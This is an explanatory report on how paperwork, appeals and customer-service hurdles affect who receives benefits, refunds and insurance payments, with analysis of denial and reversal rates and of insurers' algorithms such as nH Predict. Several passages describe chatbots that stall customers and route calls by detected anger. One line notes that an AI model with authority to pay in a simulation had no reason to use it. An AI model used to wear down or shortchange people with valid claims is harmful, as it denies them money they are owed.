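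Letters can help people claim a benefit without mentioning it. In a large experiment summarised by the American Bar Foundation (2022), IRS letters about free tax preparation modestly increased the number of people filing returns, and many of the new filers claimed tax credits.

### Closed offices and longer queues

Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied the effects of closing 118 US Social Security Administration field offices. They compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs several years later. Staff in these offices help people apply for disability benefits in person but do not make the medical decisions.

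Applications fell by 10%, but the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16%. If, say, 100 people had applied and 50 had succeeded before a closure, 90 would have applied and 42 succeeded afterwards, and the success rate would have dropped from 50% to about 47%. If the extra trouble had mainly put off people with weak claims, the success rate would have risen.

People with moderately severe conditions were the most likely to drop out. According to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, applications fell by 34% among people with medium-severity disabilities and 17% among those with high-severity ones, but by less than 5% among both the mildest and the most severe cases. They fell by 14% among people who had not finished high school and by 5% among college graduates.

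The typical wait for a walk-in visitor at a neighbouring office rose by less than five minutes and the average processing time by 3.4 days, but the number of applications that took more than 40 days rose by 70%. Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the fall in applications to congestion at the remaining offices and only 4% to the longer drive. They suggest that congestion matters more because it also affects people who phone.

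The people who gave up behaved as if an hour of their time were worth $100, nearly four times the $27 used to price Prather's appeal. At $100 an hour, her eleven hours would cost $1,100, and with an 80% chance of winning she would not contest any bill below $1,375. The $100 rate comes from people who were about to apply for disability benefits, so it may not hold for insured patients. It probably reflects dread and discouragement as well as time, and patients feel those too.

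Deshpande and Li estimate that the closures cost society 5.4 times as much as they saved, a net loss of $1.2 billion. If only the most severely disabled people deserve benefits, the closures are a net gain. Whether a burden screens people well therefore depends partly on who should get the money. When a payer wrongly denies a claim, that question is already settled, because the claim was valid under the payer's own rules.

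### Waiting, and losing once

Prather waited 58 days for her insurer to reject her internal appeal, then had to decide whether to continue. She did, and waited another 42 days for the independent reviewer's answer. A claimant who initially expected an 80% chance of winning might reasonably lower that estimate to 30% after a second refusal. If the remaining work cost $150, continuing would then make sense only for a bill above $500.

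A patient who loses an internal appeal may give the second refusal too much weight, since the same company made both decisions. If she mistakes the appeal for an outside opinion, she will give up too soon. She also has less energy left than when she started.

Some systems have several more rounds. People refused US disability benefits can, in most states, first ask the office that refused them to look again. They can then appeal to an administrative law judge, an appeals council and finally a federal court. Deshpande and Li note that only a very small fraction of cases reach federal court.

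### Why people say they don't appeal

Surveys can show reasons for giving up that enrolment figures don't. In *Designing for Contestation*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) describe Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users about content moderation. Of these, 245 had chosen not to appeal, some because they did not know how and others because they thought nobody would reply.

The experiences of the 230 who did appeal partly support this. Some said the platform had told them they could appeal but not how, and others never got an answer. People who don't appeal because they expect no answer may therefore be right about the system. But patients may try harder when they stand to lose $1,900 rather than a post.

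According to Yaver, older people often have more serious health needs and less spare money, so a denial of coverage harms them more and they have a harder time paying for the care themselves. A doctor's office can sometimes handle the appeal, but rural practices may lack the staff, which leaves the patient to do it. If so, a patient's chance of overturning a wrong denial depends partly on how many administrators the doctor employs.

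Surveys miss why some people drop out at the start of the process. Someone who threw the letter away unopened cannot explain why she didn't appeal, because she may not know there was anything to appeal.

### When paperwork screens usefully

The best evidence that paperwork can save money sensibly comes from Medicare's drug plans. In *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*, Brot, Burn and colleagues (2024) studied low-income members whom the government had randomly assigned to plans because they had not chosen one. Some plans required prior authorization for a given drug and others covered it without it. Nearly all members stayed in their assigned plan, so the researchers could compare similar people who faced different rules.

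Prior authorization reduced use of a restricted drug by 26.9%. About half of the people it deterred took a related drug instead, and the other half took none. The restrictions lowered drug spending by about $96 per person a year and added roughly $10 in paperwork costs, an estimate based on earlier studies. Insurers seemed to choose well which drugs to restrict. Extending the requirement to every drug would have cost more in paperwork than it saved. Software that lowered the cost of handling requests could make it worthwhile to restrict cheaper drugs too.

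Whether the saving was worthwhile depends on which patients went without the drugs. Brot and colleagues put the patients' loss at about $56 per person a year if those who gave up valued the drugs least, and about $207 if they were a random selection. After paperwork costs, the net result is a gain of roughly $30 in the first case and a loss of roughly $121 in the second. The estimated health effects do not settle the question because they are too imprecise to rule out either serious harm or a real improvement.

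Other studies disagree about whom burdens keep out. Deshpande and Li found that office closures excluded people who would have qualified. They contrast this with an experiment in Indonesia by Alatas and colleagues, in which requiring households to apply in person, instead of enrolling them automatically, screened out better-off families.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the Pennsylvania food stamp experiment. Deshpande and Li cite it as a case where hassle improved targeting, because the people who enrolled after getting letters or help had higher incomes and better health than those who enrolled without them. Brot and colleagues list it among studies that tend to show hurdles excluding the people with the most to gain. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo's own results lend some support to each reading, since they found that difference in income and health but also found that the 70%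 who never phoned looked needier than the people who did.

One explanation is that the first people helped by removing an obstacle are those who were already close to getting past it. Someone who is ill, has poor English and rarely opens official mail may face several obstacles, and a better phone service removes only one. *Transaction Costs and the Take-up of Social Safety Net Programs* (Kleinman, 2024) found that simpler food stamp enrolment for older people on another benefit raised take-up by about 18%, with signs of a larger effect among those more likely to go short of food. Automatic enrolment, which spares people most of the steps, worked best.

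Brot and colleagues suggest that burdens work better when they produce information. A doctor filling in a prior authorization form has to explain why the patient needs this drug and what else she has tried, and the insurer can use the answers. Brot and colleagues cite research on physical therapy in which most of the benefit came from the insurer's monitoring and little from the effort required. By that test, it was reasonable to ask Prather for her treatment notes, since her claim depended on them. If the insurer had kept her on hold for an hour, it would have learned only that she was willing to wait.

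Program Integrity Alliance's *Prioritizing Prevention* (2026) argues that checks before payment can greatly reduce fraud with little hassle for legitimate recipients. To do so, the checks have to examine the claim itself. If they save money mainly because people abandon the process, the savings are poor evidence of how much fraud there was.

### Customer service in tiers

The complaint line itself can determine how much an organisation pays out, as in Dukes and Zhu's model, where front-line staff have limited authority to pay. Dukes and Zhu had interviewed call-centre managers as part of a study of more than a dozen companies in finance, technology and travel, most of which had at least two levels of staff.

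A simplified example shows how this arrangement saves a company money. Suppose the company owes 1,000 customers $100 each, and the hassle of reaching a manager costs each customer between $0 and $100, with customers spread evenly across that range. If the front line offers nothing, everyone goes on to a manager and the company pays the full $100,000. If it offers $50, the half with lower hassle costs go on and get $100, while the others settle for $50, which saves the company $25,000. No other opening offer saves more, because a lower one sends more customers to a manager and a higher one pays too much to those who settle.

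The company has to weigh the saving against lost business. If each of the 500 customers who settled would have brought in $200 of future profit, the company loses money once more than a quarter of them leave. Dukes and Zhu argue in *Why is customer service so bad?* that companies with few competitors have less reason to worry about losing customers. Consumers in one survey were most frustrated with airlines and with internet, cable and telephone companies. The article also cites surveys suggesting that women, African Americans and Latinos may find customer service more of a hassle. If they do, they will get smaller refunds on average for the same complaint.

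It is less certain how much of the hassle companies intend. Calls arrive unpredictably, so some queues are unavoidable even at a company that wants to answer quickly. Zhu told the Star Tribune, in *'Your call is important to us'*, that the two had relied on anecdotes and published reports and had not measured customer service across industries. Their model explains how hassle can be profitable, but it can't show what share of a given phone queue exists for that reason.

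### Chatbots as gatekeepers

A chatbot can do the front-line agent's job for less. In The Conversation's *Why bad customer service won't improve anytime soon*, Dukes and Zhu describe automated systems that monitor the tone and pace of a caller's voice. The software transfers the call to an experienced member of staff only if it detects enough anger to suggest that the customer might leave.

They don't name a company that does this, so it is hard to know how common the practice is. But sorting callers by anger would be close to predicting who will appeal and paying those people. A polite caller with a good claim could get less than an angry caller with a bad one. Insurers would have a similar incentive to send a call to someone with authority only when the caller mentioned a lawyer or a regulator.

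Chatbots also make it cheaper for companies to waste people's time. When a human agent spends an hour refusing a refund, the company pays an hour's wages, which gives it a reason to settle. A chatbot can hold thousands of such conversations at once for very little money. Companies could already stall people cheaply with recorded menus and hold music, but a chatbot can also keep requesting more documents.

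The same software could make contesting easier. A chatbot that could accept Prather's treatment notes, compare them with the six-week rule and reverse the denial would have spared her most of the eleven hours. The insurer would have to give the chatbot the authority to pay and a reason to do so. Claude Opus 4.6 had the authority to pay in the vending machine simulation, but it had no such reason to use it.

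### Disputing a credit report

Credit reporting shows how a complaint channel can lose the substance of a complaint. Equifax, Experian and TransUnion dominate the business in the US. They collect records from lenders and other firms, known as furnishers, and sell reports to businesses deciding whether to offer someone a loan, a job or a home. A credit bureau can save money by spending less on staff to handle disputes, though it doesn't keep disputed money as an insurer does. A person with an error in her file can't easily punish the bureau by going elsewhere, because its paying customers include the lenders.

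US federal law gives people the right to dispute errors on their credit reports. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau explains in *How do I dispute an error on my credit report?* that fixing an error generally means contacting both the credit bureau and the company that supplied the information. The credit bureau must forward the dispute to that company and reinvestigate.

Credit bureaus send disputes to the companies that reported the debts through a shared system called e-OSCAR. According to Cento Law's *e-OSCAR*, a bureau employee reads the letter, chooses one of 29 three-digit codes for the type of error, and may add a line or two of explanation. Codes are a sensible way to sort thousands of letters a day, but when someone writes three pages about a settled debt, the company that reported it may receive only a category and a short note, and may check only whether its own records still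 match the credit report.

In January 2025, the CFPB sued Experian, alleging in its *Complaint* (2025) that the company fails people "at every stage of the dispute process." Judge Michelle Williams Court set out many of the details in the US District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The CFPB alleges that Experian sometimes used a generic code meaning that the consumer "did not provide specific dispute", even when the consumer had been specific and a better code was available. It also alleges that people who went online to dispute a debt they had settled had to choose "Account paid in full", because the website had no separate option for settled debts.

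The CFPB also alleges that Experian accepted nonsensical answers from furnishers, such as an overdue balance larger than the total owed, or a first missed payment a month after the customer had cleared the debt. It says that between January 2018 and October 2021 the company failed to forward more than 2 million disputes within the required five business days.

No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true. According to Law360, Experian called the suit an "attempt to legislate through enforcement" and argued that it came too late. In March 2025 the judge refused the CFPB's request to pause the case while the agency's new acting director reviewed it. In May she ruled that the credit reporting claims were adequately pleaded, though some needed amending because of time limits. She dismissed two claims of unfair practices because the CFPB had not adequately alleged substantial injury,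 according to the law firm Orrick (2025).

The CFPB amended its complaint twice, and in October 2025 the judge told Experian to answer it. The latest event on the CFPB's case page, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, is a 26 January 2026 ruling on Experian's defences. The two sides were still exchanging evidence then.

Many people have taken their disputes to the regulator. The CFPB (2025) received more than 5.6 million complaints between January 2024 and June 2025, about 3.9 million of them against the three big credit bureaus. The count doesn't show how many complaints were justified. Outsiders could at least use people's own accounts to see where disputes went wrong and look for patterns, but ProPublica's *Dispatches* (2026) reported that the CFPB decided in 2026 to stop publishing them.

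## What appeal and reversal rates can and cannot show

American health insurers have to report, for some kinds of plan, how many denials they issue and what happens when people appeal. The reversal rate covers only the denials people contest, and they contest so few that the true error rate across all denials could be almost anything. A high reversal rate therefore does not prove that most denials are wrong.

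### The latest figures

The largest set of prior authorization figures comes from Medicare Advantage. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research group KFF, insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and insurers reversed 80.7% of the ones appealed. In 2023, according to KFF, insurers issued 3.2 million denials, people appealed 11.7% of them, and insurers reversed 81.7% of those appealed. In 2019, people appealed only 7.5% of denials.

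In traditional Medicare, the government pays for care directly and no insurer profits from a denial. The program requires prior authorization for only a few services. People in it appealed 6.4% of denials in 2022 and won 28.7% of those appeals.

The US health department's inspector general reviewed decisions that 19 Medicare Advantage companies made in June 2024 about care after a hospital stay. People appealed 18% of denied nursing facility admissions, and insurers reversed the denial in 95% of those appeals, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). For inpatient rehabilitation, people appealed 31% of denials and won 43% of the appeals. For long-term care hospitals, both figures were 36%, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

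The figures for plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for individual insurance, are quite different, and they cover bills for care already given. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports about 85 million denied in-network claims, 19% of all such claims. Customers appealed at least 262,982 of the denials, or roughly 0.3%, and insurers upheld 66% of those they reconsidered. About 4% of the people who lost went on to independent review. In an earlier KFF survey, only 34% of marketplace customers knew they had a right to independent review.

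The 0.3% appeal rate overstates attrition. A quarter of the recorded reasons for denial were administrative, a category that includes duplicate bills and missing information, and only 5% concerned medical necessity. People have little reason to appeal a rejected duplicate bill. If a clinic files a fresh claim and the insurer pays it, the original still counts as denied. The reversal rate is also unstable. It fell from 44% to 34% in one year; KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* reports that insurers upheld 56% of appealed denials in the earlier year.

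The most detailed recent evidence on independent review comes from New York. Joseph Dov Bruch of the University of Chicago and colleagues examined 51,394 external appeals that closed between May 2019 and December 2025, in a research letter summarised in ACDIS's *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review experts, analysis says*. Reviewers reversed 46.7% of the denials overall and 78.4% of those for home health care. Healthcare Dive reported that the reversal rate rose from 38% in 2019 to almost 53% in 2025, and ranged from about 36% at one insurer to 85% at another. All these patients had already lost an appeal to their insurer. The study didn't have data on every denial issued in the state, so it can't show how many other patients would have won an external appeal.

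### Why reversals overstate errors

People tend to appeal the denials they expect to overturn. *Variation in medical claim denials* cites research in which appealing cost providers about half of the revenue in dispute. At that cost, a hospital should appeal only if it thinks it has a better than even chance of winning. Most of its appeals would then succeed even if the insurer rarely made mistakes.

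The figures for care after a hospital stay fit this account. In 2023 an average stay cost traditional Medicare $16,000 in a nursing facility, $24,000 in inpatient rehabilitation and $43,000 in a long-term care hospital. A weaker case is worth pursuing when more money is at stake, and people did appeal denials of the two more expensive kinds of care more often than denials of nursing facility care, and won less often. This is limited evidence, though, because it covers only three kinds of care, and each has its own medical criteria.

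People who appeal don't always have strong cases. In *Can I Stay, or Must I Go Now?*, a study of one nursing facility, 47 of 453 short-term patients appealed their discharge, and 77% of them lost their final appeal. Patients who are afraid to go home may appeal even if they are likely to lose.

New evidence also inflates the reversal rate. According to AHIP, the insurers' trade association, reversals often happen because a doctor's office sends information missing from the original request (Connole, 2026, *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*). Ellen Prather won her appeal with treatment notes that her insurer had never seen. Whether the original denial counts as an error depends on whether it is judged by the records the insurer had or by the care she needed.

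A reversal can also fit AHIP's explanation when the original denial was a mistake. In one case the inspector general examined, an insurer refused a CT scan to a woman with endometrial cancer, then approved it five weeks later after her doctor appealed and sent more information. A panel of doctors found that the original request had already contained enough evidence for approval.

Finally, an insurer may reverse a denial because reviewing the appeal costs more than paying the claim. If a review costs $200, the insurer saves money by paying any appealed claim below $200, valid or not. That can't explain a 95% reversal rate on nursing stays that cost $16,000, but KFF suggests another reason. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and a loss there hurts the plan's public star rating for quality. An insurer that expects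 few appeals may prefer to concede them.

Plans without automatic independent review reverse a smaller share of appealed denials. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected 2025 figures from the largest insurers and found reversal rates of 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans run by private insurers, and 43% in marketplace plans. The 67% doesn't necessarily mean that Medicare Advantage insurers became stricter after 2024, because KFF calculated it differently and left out urgent requests and smaller companies.

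A reversal rate reflects the reviewers' judgment as well as the insurer's. Becker's Payer Issues' *Health plans losing nearly half of cases that reach independent medical review* describes a study of four states in which reviewers reversed most denials in California but fewer than a third in Washington. Part of that gap may reflect differences in the cases.

### How little the figures pin down

Suppose, for the moment, that every appeal reaches the right answer. Write a for the appeal rate, w for the reversal rate and u for the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. The error rate is then

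e = a × w + (1 − a) × u

In Medicare Advantage, about 12% of denials are appealed and about 81% of those are overturned, so appeals overturn about 9.7% of all denials. Nobody knows how many of the 88% that were never appealed were wrong. Assuming appeals are decided correctly, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 10%, if every unappealed denial was right, to about 98%, if every one was wrong.

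| Denials | People appealed | Insurer or agency reversed | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all prior authorization, 2023–24 | 12% | 81% | 10% | 98% |
| Medicare Advantage, nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Medicare Advantage, inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Traditional Medicare, prior authorization, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 2% | 95% |
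| HealthCare.gov plans, in-network claims, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

The gap between the two bounds is always 1 − a, the share of denials that nobody appealed. The reversal rate moves the range up or down but can't narrow it. To cut the Medicare Advantage range in half, people would have to appeal 56% of denials instead of 12%.

Even these bounds assume that appeals always reach the right answer, which they don't. The lower bound falls if insurers conceded some appeals against correct denials, and the upper bound rises if they wrongly upheld other denials. A lawsuit alleges that nH Predict, a program that forecasts how long patients will need nursing care, has a "90% error rate", but that figure has the same weakness because it is a reversal rate.

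### Re-deciding a random sample

The direct way to estimate u, the missing number, is to re-decide some denials that nobody appealed. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) reports results from a random sample that included such cases. The data are old, covering denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019.

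Inspectors drew 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials at random, giving less weight to the insurers with the most denials and correcting for that afterwards. They discarded 70 cases that didn't belong, such as duplicate bills, which left 247 prior authorization denials and 183 payment denials. Coding specialists checked the denials against the rules that insurers had cited, and doctors reviewed the 162 cases that depended on medical need. One doctor could find that a patient hadn't needed the care, but a panel of three had to agree before finding that the patient had needed it, so the method favored the insurers.

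An estimated 13.3% of the denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%). Appeal figures alone leave a range of possible error rates about 90 percentage points wide, and reviewing 247 files narrowed it to about ten. Applying the 80% reversal rate to all denials would have overstated the error rate about sixfold. Among denied payment requests, where the provider had already treated the patient, 18.1% met the rules (95% confidence interval 11.7% to 26.8%).

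In the audit, 2.8% of prior authorization denials were both wrong and reversed within three months, so insurers had corrected only about a fifth of the wrong ones. Within the sample, they had reversed every wrong denial that anyone appealed, and the others still stood because nobody had appealed them. Insurers had corrected about 35% of the wrong payment denials. This higher rate fits the idea that billing offices contest denials more readily than patients do, though both estimates are imprecise.

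In an essay by Miranda Yaver, filed with the North Dakota Legislature (2025), a doctor employed by the insurer Elevance says that reviewers get perhaps 10 or 15 minutes per case and that "we're told denying things is OK because people can appeal." If the doctor's account is accurate, the company was relying on appeals to correct wrong denials, but across large Medicare Advantage insurers in 2019, appeals left about four in five wrong denials uncorrected.

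The audit can also be compared, though only roughly, with that year's appeal figures, which cover a full year and more insurers. People appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019 and won more than 80% of the time, so insurers reversed at least 6% of all denials on appeal. The audit's 2.8% is about half of that, so perhaps half of the reversals came from new documents or concessions rather than a misjudged file, although with sampling error the share could be anywhere from about a twentieth to about three-quarters. The denials nobody appealed were wrong about 11% of the time. Patients who didn't appeal were much less likely to have a winning case than those who did, but there were so many of them that they accounted for most of the mistakes.

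#### Wrong under which rules

The 13.3% figure depends on which denials count as wrong. In one audited case, which closely resembles Prather's, an insurer refused a $297 MRI scan to a 91-year-old with worsening back pain because the patient had not completed six weeks of supervised treatment. Medicare's rule contained no such requirement, and the panel thought the scan necessary. But Medicare officials at CMS told the inspectors that insurers could add their own criteria if these were based on evidence and did not contradict Medicare's, so the inspectors couldn't say whether CMS would have considered some of these denials improper. A rule that took effect for 2024 makes it clearer that Medicare Advantage coverage can't be more restrictive than traditional Medicare.

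The estimate also misses some people. Inspectors worked from records the insurers supplied, so they would probably have counted a denial as correct if the patient's proof had never reached the insurer, as Prather's hadn't at first.

Insurers have adopted a lot of software since 2019, and the error rate may have risen or fallen. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, write that concrete evidence on how well AI tools perform in insurance decisions "remains scarce", and that many insurers don't document the accuracy of the models they use. The inspector general's 2026 findings are based on appeal outcomes, so they can't replace the 2019 estimate, but they do raise some concern about nursing care. If insurers were right to reverse the denials they reversed, the error rate for nursing care was at least 17%, which is higher than the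 2019 estimate for all services. The 17% doesn't include any mistakes among the 82% of denials that nobody appealed.

### Identical figures, different insurers

Two hypothetical insurers, Alder and Birch, each deny 10,000 requests worth $1,000 apiece. At both, people appeal 1,200 denials and win 972, so both insurers publish a 12% appeal rate and an 81% reversal rate. Alder's reversals mostly happen after doctors send missing notes, and 500 of its 8,800 unappealed denials were wrong. Birch already had the evidence on file when it issued the denials it later reversed, and 3,500 of its unappealed denials were wrong. Alder therefore keeps $500,000 that it owed, and Birch keeps $3.5 million. Re-reviewing a random sample of 300 unappealed denials from each insurer would reveal about 17 mistakes at Alder and about 119 at Birch.

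Low appeal rates and high reversal rates are therefore weak evidence that insurers profit when patients give up. Patients may not appeal because the denial was right, the doctor sent a corrected request instead, or another treatment worked. Traditional Medicare has an even lower appeal rate, though no insurer profits from its denials. Kathleen Holt, Connecticut's state health care advocate, told ProPublica that insurers "know that people don't appeal" and can be more aggressive as a result. Her office settles about 80% of its cases in the patient's favour, but those patients chose to seek help, so they are as self-selected as other appellants.

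The evidence would be stronger if a payer that keeps what it saves by denying claims had a high error rate among unappealed denials, in cases where the file already contained proof that the claim should have been paid. It would be stronger still if the errors were concentrated where appeals are rare, such as on small claims or among people with nobody to help them, and if the same administrator made fewer errors for self-funded employers, who keep the savings from denials.

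All of this could still begin as an accident. In one case from the 2022 audit, an insurer's system had matched a physical therapy provider to the wrong tax number and refused a $108 bill as out-of-network. The insurer noticed only when the inspectors asked for the file, and then found that the fault might have affected 163 other payment requests. Until then, it had unintentionally been keeping money it owed. Whether it then paid the other 163 requests or waited for those providers to complain would be better evidence of its motives than any reversal rate.

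## Algorithms in private health insurance claims

Company records can show what an insurer knew about its denials, and some have become public for two claims programs, nH Predict and PxDx. nH Predict forecasts how many days of nursing care a patient will need after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth owns it, and Humana has a contract with the company that built it. PxDx, a Cigna program, checks whether a billed test or treatment matches the patient's diagnosis. Patients have sued all three insurers, but much of what is publicly known still comes from journalism and from allegations that have not been tested at trial.

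Software has helped set insurance payouts for decades. In the 1990s, Allstate and other American car insurers began using Colossus, a program that suggested a settlement range based on an adjuster's description of an injury. Each insurer could tune the program to past settlements, so a company that entered low settlements would get low suggestions. In 2010, Allstate agreed to pay $10 million to end state regulators' inquiry into its use of the program.

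### A forecast that can become a deadline

In June 2019 a patient entered a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay. A sheet from naviHealth's nH Predict program, obtained by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, appears to forecast a stay of 16.6 days, based on the experience of "similar patients." According to the patient's lawyer, the company refused further coverage on the 17th day.

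The people suing UnitedHealth describe how the program works in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), which relies heavily on reporting by Casey Ross and Bob Herman for the health news site STAT. The program compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients. It then estimates what care she will need, how long she will stay and when she should leave.

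Such a forecast can be right on average and still be a bad rule for ending coverage. Suppose ten similar patients need 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 17, 19, 21, 23 and 26 days of care. Their average is 16.6 days, so a forecast of 16.6 for each patient is right on average. But if the insurer stops paying after day 17, four of them lose coverage while they still need care, for a total of 21 days. A better model would reduce these errors, but recovery also depends on factors that the insurer's data may not include. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026), which summarises the work of Mello and her colleagues, notes that tools for timing discharge rarely have data about the help a patient will get at home.

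Whether nH Predict causes wrong denials therefore depends on how closely staff have to follow it. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth told staff to keep nursing stays within 1% of the forecast, and disciplined or fired those who deviated. One percent of a 16.6-day stay is about four hours, so the target makes more sense as an average across many patients. If a coordinator had 50 patients with that forecast, their stays could exceed the combined forecast of 830 days by about eight days. One patient who needed nine extra days would put the coordinator over the limit unless another patient left earlier than forecast.

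The 1% figure comes from STAT's reporting. UnitedHealth Group denies it, along with the allegation about discipline, in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). The company also denies the paragraph describing the program's inputs, without saying which details are wrong. The 2019 sheet is consistent with a strict target, but one matching date could be a coincidence. Comparing several thousand forecasts with the dates coverage actually ended would provide better evidence.

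### Winning, then losing coverage again

When the insurer decides to stop paying for a nursing stay, it issues a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage. The patient can appeal to a Quality Improvement Organization, an independent body that reviews these decisions. If she loses, she can ask the same body to reconsider, then go to an administrative law judge and finally to the Medicare Appeals Council. UnitedHealth and the plaintiffs agree on these stages.

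Dale Tetzloff, a 74-year-old from Wisconsin, had a stroke in October 2022, and his doctors prescribed at least 100 days of care. The original lawsuit, as reported in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, 2023), alleged that UnitedHealthcare refused further coverage after 20 days in a nursing facility. It alleged that Tetzloff's wife appealed and won, but that the company refused again after 40 days, saying he was ready to leave. According to the lawsuit, his care cost more than $70,000 over ten months, and he died in an assisted living facility in October 2023.

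Ellen Prather had to win only once, but a patient in a nursing facility may have to win every few weeks. Each win settles only whether the patient qualified at that point. If a family has an 80% chance of winning each appeal and faces three cut-offs, it has about a 51% chance of winning all three, even if it never misses a deadline. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth deliberately restarts the process by asking for new medical records as soon as a patient wins. The company denies this. Some repetition is unavoidable because patients recover and insurers have to check whether they still need care.

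Waiting for an appeal decision is also expensive. Gene Lokken, whose estate is the first named plaintiff, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealthcare ended his nursing coverage that July. He and his family lost several appeals and, by their account, paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for almost a year, until he died. At that price, each day of waiting costs about $400 or more. A family that can't risk the money may take the patient home before the appeal is decided.

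When Prather won, her insurer had to pay the full $1,900 because she had already had the scan. But if a patient leaves nursing care early and wins her appeal a month later, the insurer owes nothing for the days of care she never received. In the formula for G, a successful appeal returns all of V, so the formula understates what an insurer can gain from wrongly ending a nursing stay.

### Denials of admission

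The largest body of internal evidence is the Senate subcommittee's October 2024 report, which draws on more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. Its denial rates cover requests for admission to a facility, not decisions to end a stay, such as those affecting Tetzloff and Lokken.

UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022.

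| Insurer and facility | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, skilled nursing | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| UnitedHealthcare, inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| UnitedHealthcare, long-term hospital | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Humana, skilled nursing | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| Humana, inpatient rehabilitation | 55.4% | 42.3% | 49.5% | 51.3% |
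| Humana, long-term hospital | 57.3% | 39.9% | 49.5% | 61.4% |
| CVS, skilled nursing | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |
| CVS, inpatient rehabilitation | 39.3% | 37.9% | 45.9% | 48.1% |
| CVS, long-term hospital | 61.7% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 72.5% |

UnitedHealthcare began moving its post-acute care to naviHealth in 2021, and 2022 was the first full year under naviHealth. This timing makes nH Predict a likely contributor to the increase in denials. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) on evidence in the Lokken case links the tool to the increase, stating that the company's denial rate more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019.

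The facility figures don't support such a direct connection. UnitedHealth gave the court a sworn declaration that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation facilities or long-term hospitals, and the judge accepted it because the plaintiffs offered no evidence against it. Multiplying each denial rate by the number of requests gives about 26,200 denials in 2020 and 74,500 in 2022. Rehabilitation facilities and long-term hospitals account for roughly 22,000 of the 48,300 additional denials, or 46%.

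That leaves nursing facilities, where UnitedHealth says that nH Predict did not decide admissions either. Humana had a contract with naviHealth throughout these years, but its denial rate for nursing facilities was lower in 2022 than in 2019. nH Predict can't explain the whole rise at UnitedHealthcare, and the admission figures alone don't show that it explains any of the rise. naviHealth may still have contributed to the rise in other ways, since it ran the reviews as well as the software.

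#### Software that only approves

A UnitedHealthcare test gives clearer evidence of how automation can raise denials. In early 2021 the company tested an "Auto Authorization Model" that could approve requests automatically but not deny them, and sent the rest to staff. The model factored in how often the company already denied a service, the potential for fraud and waste, and the labour that an automatic approval would save. According to committee minutes, testing produced faster reviews but also "an increase in adverse determination rate," meaning more denials.

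According to the minutes, the increase came from staff "finding contraindicated evidence missed in the original review." That may be true, since reviewers who no longer have to look at easy cases can read difficult ones more carefully, and some earlier approvals may have been mistakes. But staff who know the software did not approve a request may also look harder for reasons to refuse it. The minutes don't record whether anyone checked the extra denials against an independent second opinion. The committee tentatively approved the model the following month, though it worried about the cost of more manual reviews.

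UnitedHealthcare also handled more than four times as many requests for home health care in 2022 as in 2021. In traditional Medicare, a month of home visits cost about $1,900 on average in 2022, compared with about $14,650 for a nursing facility stay, so an insurer can save a lot by sending patients home. The company told the subcommittee that the growth had other causes. It said that it had started requiring prior authorization for some home care that hadn't needed it, that Medicare had shortened the standard billing period from 60 days to 30, and that patients had come to prefer care at home. The subcommittee's data don't show how many home care patients had first been refused a nursing facility.

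#### Training people to deny

Humana's denial rate for stays in long-term hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, and the documents suggest that training contributed more than software. In November and December 2021, the company gave more than 100 reviewers two practice cases on these hospitals, and the correct answer in both was to deny the request. One presentation stressed that the hospitals were a "high-cost intervention" and suggested "surprise questions" for the patient's doctor. Two years earlier, a medical director had called changes to the company's letter templates "important for denial purposes" because they would help denials survive an appeal.

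Part of the rise was a return to normal after Humana relaxed some rules during the pandemic, and its 2022 rate was only 7% above the 2019 rate in relative terms. The revised letter templates were also easier to understand and stated the medical criteria accurately. An insurer may reasonably want reviewers to know what an expensive treatment costs. The selection of examples is more worrying, because reviewers who practise only on cases that deserve denial may get into the habit of denying cases that don't.

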